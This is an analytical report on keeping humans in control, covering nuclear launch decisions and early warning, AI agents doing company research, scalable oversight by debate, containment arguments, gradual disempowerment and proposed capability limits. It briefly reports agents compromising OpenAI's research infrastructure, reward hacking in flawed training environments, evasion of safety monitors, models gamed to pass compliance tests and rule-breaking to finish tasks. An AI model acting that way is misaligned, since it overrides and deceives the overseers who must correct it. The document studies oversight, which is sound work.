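RAND describes the Soviet system often called Dead Hand as automated and able to launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at its reserve post have. Soviet documents indicate that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it had too little support among the leadership and the system never operated that way.

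These accounts are partly compatible, since officers in a bunker could decide to launch without orders from leaders who were already dead. The evidence suggests that Perimeter automated sending the launch order but left the decision to a person, though perhaps a fairly junior one. The evidence does not rule out later changes to the system.

Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch early. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Soviet insiders said the system was meant to restrain leaders in a crisis. A leader who is sure the country can retaliate later has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. People who worked on such a system have an interest in describing it favorably, but the reasoning is sound.

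### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

| Who and when | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control", however it uses AI |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
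| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, law for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, which should require "positive human actions" |
| Russia, 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" |
| United States, May 2026 | Both informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |

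France repeated the 2022 commitment in its own 2026 report, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged the nuclear powers that had not yet published such policies to do so.

The latest statement came from Shenzhen in November 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer. Bessent ruled out autonomy for "major military actions" without saying what counts as major, according to Faisal (2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed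 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of this amounts to a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily disavow launches by AI but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The American law states a policy that a later Congress could change.

How much these commitments restrict software also depends on their wording. Under the 2024 joint statement, software could do everything up to the decision itself. The American promise of 2026 also covers the information on which the president decides, but an officer who only reads out a computer's assessment might count as a human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by such terms. Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international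 agreements because the law does not define it.

### Deciding on a machine's picture

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning in the United States is already partly automated, and that AI could change how computers process, verify and present the data. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. He was referring to the analysis of large amounts of data, which is very different from launching missiles but may influence what a president hears.

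Supporters hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt it, because someone has to check the result:

time gained = minutes the AI saves − extra minutes needed to check it

If AI shortened the first ten minutes of Blair's timeline to seven, but officers needed four minutes to check its conclusion, the president would have six minutes instead of seven. Checking takes longer when nobody can see how the system reached its answer. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements, so they show only that the gain may disappear. An AI system that used separate sensors might even speed up checking by providing a second source like the one that ended the 1979 alarm.

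Checking remains necessary even if the AI is very accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes once a century on average, and the system never misses one but gives a false alarm once a decade. Ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Soviet officers knew how often their equipment failed, and Podvig counts this knowledge among the things that kept them safe. Officers with a system that had been right for years would be more prone to automation bias, and might not question its first serious mistake.

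AI could also influence the choice of response. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, warned that leaders might receive a menu of counterattacks devised by algorithms. The president would still choose, but perhaps without seeing the option of waiting. Kimball proposes "firebreaks" under which early-warning AI would have no physical connection to launch authority and AI would not select nuclear targets. The first measure would stop a faulty program from launching missiles, but the program's output could still persuade a president to launch them.

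### Why people can keep this decision

Nuclear launch decisions are rare enough for humans to make each one. A programmer may have to approve 200 commands a day, but no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. A state can afford to keep trained crews, several command centres and separate sensors ready for a decision that may never come.

A mistaken launch would also be catastrophic for the side that made it, since the other side would probably retaliate. By contrast, an army that loses a few drones to bad software can fix the software and carry on. In the payoff model for armed drones, a mistaken launch corresponds to an error so harmful that restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

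A country whose weapons can survive a first strike gains little from launching quickly. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, at least five minutes after the first warheads explode. The seven-minute limit therefore applies to the missiles in silos, not to the whole arsenal. The Soviet military made a similar calculation. According to a document Podvig cites, it assumed that only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

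Competition has nevertheless shortened the time to decide. The National Security Archive (2019) found a Strategic Air Command history from 1968 that called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles, and later administrations added the option to the war plans. Russia's 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant partly to keep attackers uncertain, and that the underlying procedures have probably changed little.

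### Giving leaders more time

Another way to keep people in control is to change the situation so that a slow decision is good enough, which submarines and hardened command posts can help to do. If a president can wait to see whether warheads explode, a false alarm will be recognized as false within half an hour.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Congress, recommends several steps in this direction. The government could look for signs of an attack before any missile leaves the ground, train advisers for the emergency call, and make the weapons and communications links harder to destroy. It could also develop non-nuclear responses for some situations.

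But Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option to launch promptly. They argue that the option helps deter an attack by complicating an enemy's plans. They add that, in an extreme case, a president may need to use it before the weapons or the means of commanding them are destroyed. Kimball disagrees in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) and wants the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation.

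The disagreement is about whether the extra deterrence is worth the risk of acting on a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues themselves call the American forces "highly survivable" and think a president is unlikely to face pressure to use them before losing them. If they are right, the silo missiles add little to what submarines already provide. The case for prompt launch is stronger if an attack could cut the president off from the submarines, and that possibility is a reason to invest in communications first.

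Simpler measures, such as advance notice of rocket launches, can also help. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket from Norway, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later updated its notification procedures. If the right officers receive a notice beforehand, they don't have to work out within minutes whether the rocket is an attack.

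### Promises nobody can check

One objection is that no state can verify another's promise to keep a human in control. As with drones, a system that keeps a human in control may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, and nuclear launch software runs inside some of the most secret facilities in the world. States may also doubt a statement that is true. Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union declared in 1982 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, although Podvig says that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on US strategic forces.

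The objection matters less for the launch decision itself. A government that let a machine make this decision would endanger its own survival for a small gain in speed, so it has reason to keep the promise even if nobody is checking. The promise probably changes little, because the government would have the same reason to keep the decision in human hands without it.

It matters much more for AI in warning and advice. A government may see an advantage there in moving faster than its rivals, and may sincerely believe a human is still in control. Kimball suggests independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts, but states would decide how much to reveal. Perry World House is somewhat more hopeful, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and some of the testing standards for commercial AI are already public.

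The conditions that give leaders time to decide are easier to observe than software. Kimball argues that states could verify a freeze on strategic launchers with their own intelligence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Larger arsenals aimed at silos and command posts would give leaders more reason to fear losing their weapons, and so to launch on warning.

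## AI companies: control over ever more capable systems

Governments can reserve nuclear launch decisions for humans partly because those decisions almost never arise. Building an AI model takes thousands of decisions about data, code, experiments and tests, and AI companies are handing more of them to AI agents. People control autonomous systems in advance by designing and testing them, so if they lose track of how a company builds its models, they lose some of that control.

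### How much research companies delegate

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents working unaided completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

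METR's evaluators track the trend from outside the companies, using the 50 per cent time horizon that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, mostly in software. They also found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

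Longer tasks give people more to check at once. In August, each OpenAI researcher had on average about 25 hours of agent work to oversee per working day (3.1 × 8). If checking takes a tenth of the agents' running time, to pick an illustrative figure, each researcher would spend two and a half hours a day on it. The median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from just over $600 in August to $2,400 in the November report. If running time also quadrupled, checking would take ten hours a day. At any fixed fraction, checking would eventually fill the working day if running time kept growing. Researchers would then have to check less or let agents do the checking, and monitoring is already among the tasks agents do best.

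Researchers stay alert when agents succeed 46 per cent of the time, because they expect about half the results to be wrong. Once agents succeed 95 per cent of the time, researchers may become as inattentive as the programmers who approved nearly every command.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first report needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI produced these figures itself and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

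People at the company can also still stop the work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

A narrower restriction in August had less effect. OpenAI confined experiments with one class of models, called Astra, to more secure facilities, and the computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2 per cent within a week. But researchers moved to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2 per cent and offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI had controlled the models it was worried about without slowing its research much.

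### The argument from the halting problem

Some computer scientists argue that nobody can guarantee control over an AI far more intelligent than people, no matter how carefully it is built. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues base this argument on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. The theorem states that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

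Alfonseca and colleagues extend the theorem to harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

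A superintelligent machine could in principle run any program, so no containment software could be certain of recognising every dangerous one.

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no form of control offers both full safety and full human authority. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until stopping is safe. An aligned car works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to a gym without being asked, because it has calculated that exercise would do them good. At each step, the car avoids more of the passenger's mistakes, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy adds that people cannot fully explain, predict or verify the behaviour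 of a system more intelligent than themselves, and that anyone who claims they can control one should have to prove it.

### Choosing programs that people can check

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about a narrower class of programs and returns "unknown" for the rest. People can then refuse to run the programs it cannot classify. Similarly, no general method can verify every possible collision-warning program, but airlines need to verify only the one they install. Engineers have mathematically proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They could do so because they had kept it small and designed it with a proof in mind.

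This reply is weaker against Yampolskiy's argument, which concerns systems too complex for people to understand. His car example also identifies a real trade-off, but people don't have to choose the same kind of control for every situation. A passenger may want implicit control over when the car stops and explicit control over where it goes.

Today's most capable models do not belong to the class that people can verify. The halting problem is not the main reason, since a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. One difficulty is that nobody can translate "harm" into a precise property of the billions of numbers that make up a model. Another is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments (tokens), the number of different requests 100 tokens long is

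100,000^100 = 10^500

so developers can test only a tiny sample. By the same reasoning as for the Utah prescriptions, a million tests without a failure would still be compatible with about three failures per million. At a billion requests a day, that would allow 3,000 failures a day, and more if real requests are harder than the tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. It adds that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. AI companies could restrict themselves to models they can verify, but they would have to stop selling most of their products. Instead, they test models and limit what they can access. These measures may provide sufficient control over a model that drafts letters, but relying on them is much harder to defend for a model that designs its successor, because an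 undetected fault could carry over into every later model.

### Weaker judges, stronger models

People may also be able to control a system they cannot verify if they can reliably judge its work. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a way to do this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. If one answer is wrong, the opposing model can win by pointing out the flaw, so the judge does not have to find it alone.

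Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about stories that the debating models could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly without a debate and 88 per cent after one. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for correct answers more than those arguing for wrong ones.

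Some of this gain could come from hearing what is in the story. In an earlier experiment with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing the adviser, so having an opponent also helped.

A researcher who oversees an AI agent is usually in a different position, with access to all the code and data but possibly without the ability to understand them. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again worked better than a single adviser. However, it was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything but was less capable, as in questions on mathematics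 and science, the results were mixed.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, measures how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They rated ability with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 91 per cent of the points. With the same difference, the weaker overseer succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three other oversight games.

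Debate also has trouble with long arguments, because even an honest debater may be unable to find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proved that a modified form of debate can overcome this problem if the conclusion does not depend on very small errors in the individual steps. Nobody knows how often real research meets that condition.

Debate therefore looks useful for questions that have a definite answer, especially if people can verify the evidence. These experiments provide little evidence about whether it helps people judge if a line of research is worth pursuing or a model is safe enough to release. Such questions have no answer key, so experimenters cannot score the judges.

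### Losing influence without a rogue system

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if all these methods work and every AI system does what its owner wants.

They first observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ordinary people therefore have influence because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, each institution gains by using it, and those that don't fall behind. These incentives resemble those in the payoff model for armed drones. Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them.

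Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue. If workers strike or leave in protest and a fifth of that money disappears, the government loses 12 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies' profits have replaced most wages and wage taxes provide only 10 per cent of revenue, the same protest costs the government 2 per cent, and the government can more easily ignore the protest.

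Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another, which can happen without any machine disobeying anyone. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-made news and entertainment can make people more comfortable depending on it.

One reply is that handing over work is different from handing over power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that disempowerment could happen without an acute disaster, but stress that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic way back remains. They also warn that a widening gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it does not by itself prove that control has become inadequate.

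Others would point to voting and ownership. Citizens can vote whether or not they have jobs, and a parliament could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. This is a good answer for a stable democracy that acts early, but it is less reassuring for people who can't vote out their government, or if voters wait until those companies have most of the influence.

AI could also help people defend their interests, for example by explaining a proposed law or warning them that they are becoming dependent. But better advice does not remove competitive pressure. The two armies in the payoff model still face that pressure even if they understand the game.

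Another objection is that after machines replaced most farm workers, the workers' descendants found other work at higher wages. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that this was possible only because there were still tasks that people did better than machines. Their argument depends on AI becoming cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, and it is much weaker if people are still preferred for large areas of work.

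The argument is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of human influence. AI companies could supply part of one. If agents took on a larger share of high-level planning at OpenAI while researchers intervened less often, authority would be moving to AI inside the company, even if no agent had broken a rule.

### A shared limit on capability

Companies that feel they cannot slow down alone may be willing to do so together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and relax a limit only after demonstrating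 adequate safeguards.

As the yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended it a week earlier as a measure that developers could share. Companies usually report its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 40 per cent has a loss of 0.92, while one that gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account, lists OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 since GPT-6. At a loss of about 0.76, researchers noticed the model solving one difficult mathematical problem after another.

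All the leading developers, including the Chinese ones, would have to agree to the limit, because otherwise a company that stopped at it would lose ground to one that did not. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the payoff model, a limit with no penalty does not change the incentive to break it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

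### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss alone as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

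| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a cap would have permitted most of the progress in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict more today.

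Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take about

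1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years

or between 1.3 and 2.9 years. That would be a useful delay for people trying to improve oversight. It is probably an upper estimate, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the other stages of training.

Kaplan's second objection is that cheating would be easy. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Companies also measure loss on different texts and in different units, so outsiders cannot compare their numbers. Inspectors could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text, but deliberate cheating would be harder to prove. A model would look suspicious if it performed much better than its loss suggested, but o3 did so without any cheating.

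The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because a model may learn to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

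Kaplan would measure three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. Competitors would have to let these auditors examine unreleased models, which is a lot to ask. But auditors with access to computing records could notice if a company reported a pause while moving the work to another model. OpenAI's researchers moved work this way in August, though they did so openly. METR finds, however, that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

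Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that may be easier to check. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a fixed number of days before using it for AI research. Auditors would need only the date when training ended and a record of who used the model. A company could lose ground by waiting if its rivals did not. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. At the growth rate reported by METR, the time horizon of the best models increases by about 30 per cent in that time.

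Any of these rules would probably need government backing to last. Both companies also have an interest in which measure is adopted. OpenAI's critics suspect it wants a common limit to gain time, and Anthropic would have to comply with any cap it endorsed.

### Microsoft's draft code

A company can also write human control into the rules for its own models without waiting for an agreement. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

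In Yampolskiy's terms, this puts explicit control ahead of the model's own judgment. It suits office work better than driving, where stopping at once may be dangerous. It helps only if someone notices in time that the model should stop, so it cannot replace monitoring.

Microsoft can easily adopt or abandon the code because no one else has to agree to it. Testers could measure compliance fairly simply by giving a model 1,000 tasks that it can't finish without breaking a rule and counting how often it stops and reports the problem. If Microsoft designed the tests itself, it could train the model to pass them without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Outside testers could detect this by using new tasks, and customers could detect it by comparing the model's reports with records of what it had done.

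Competition could still weaken the code. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks are impossible within the rules. A model that follows the code finishes 95, while a rival that ignores the rules finishes all 100 and looks better to anyone who counts only finished tasks. Large customers could reverse the incentive to break rules by asking suppliers how many tasks their models finished that way.
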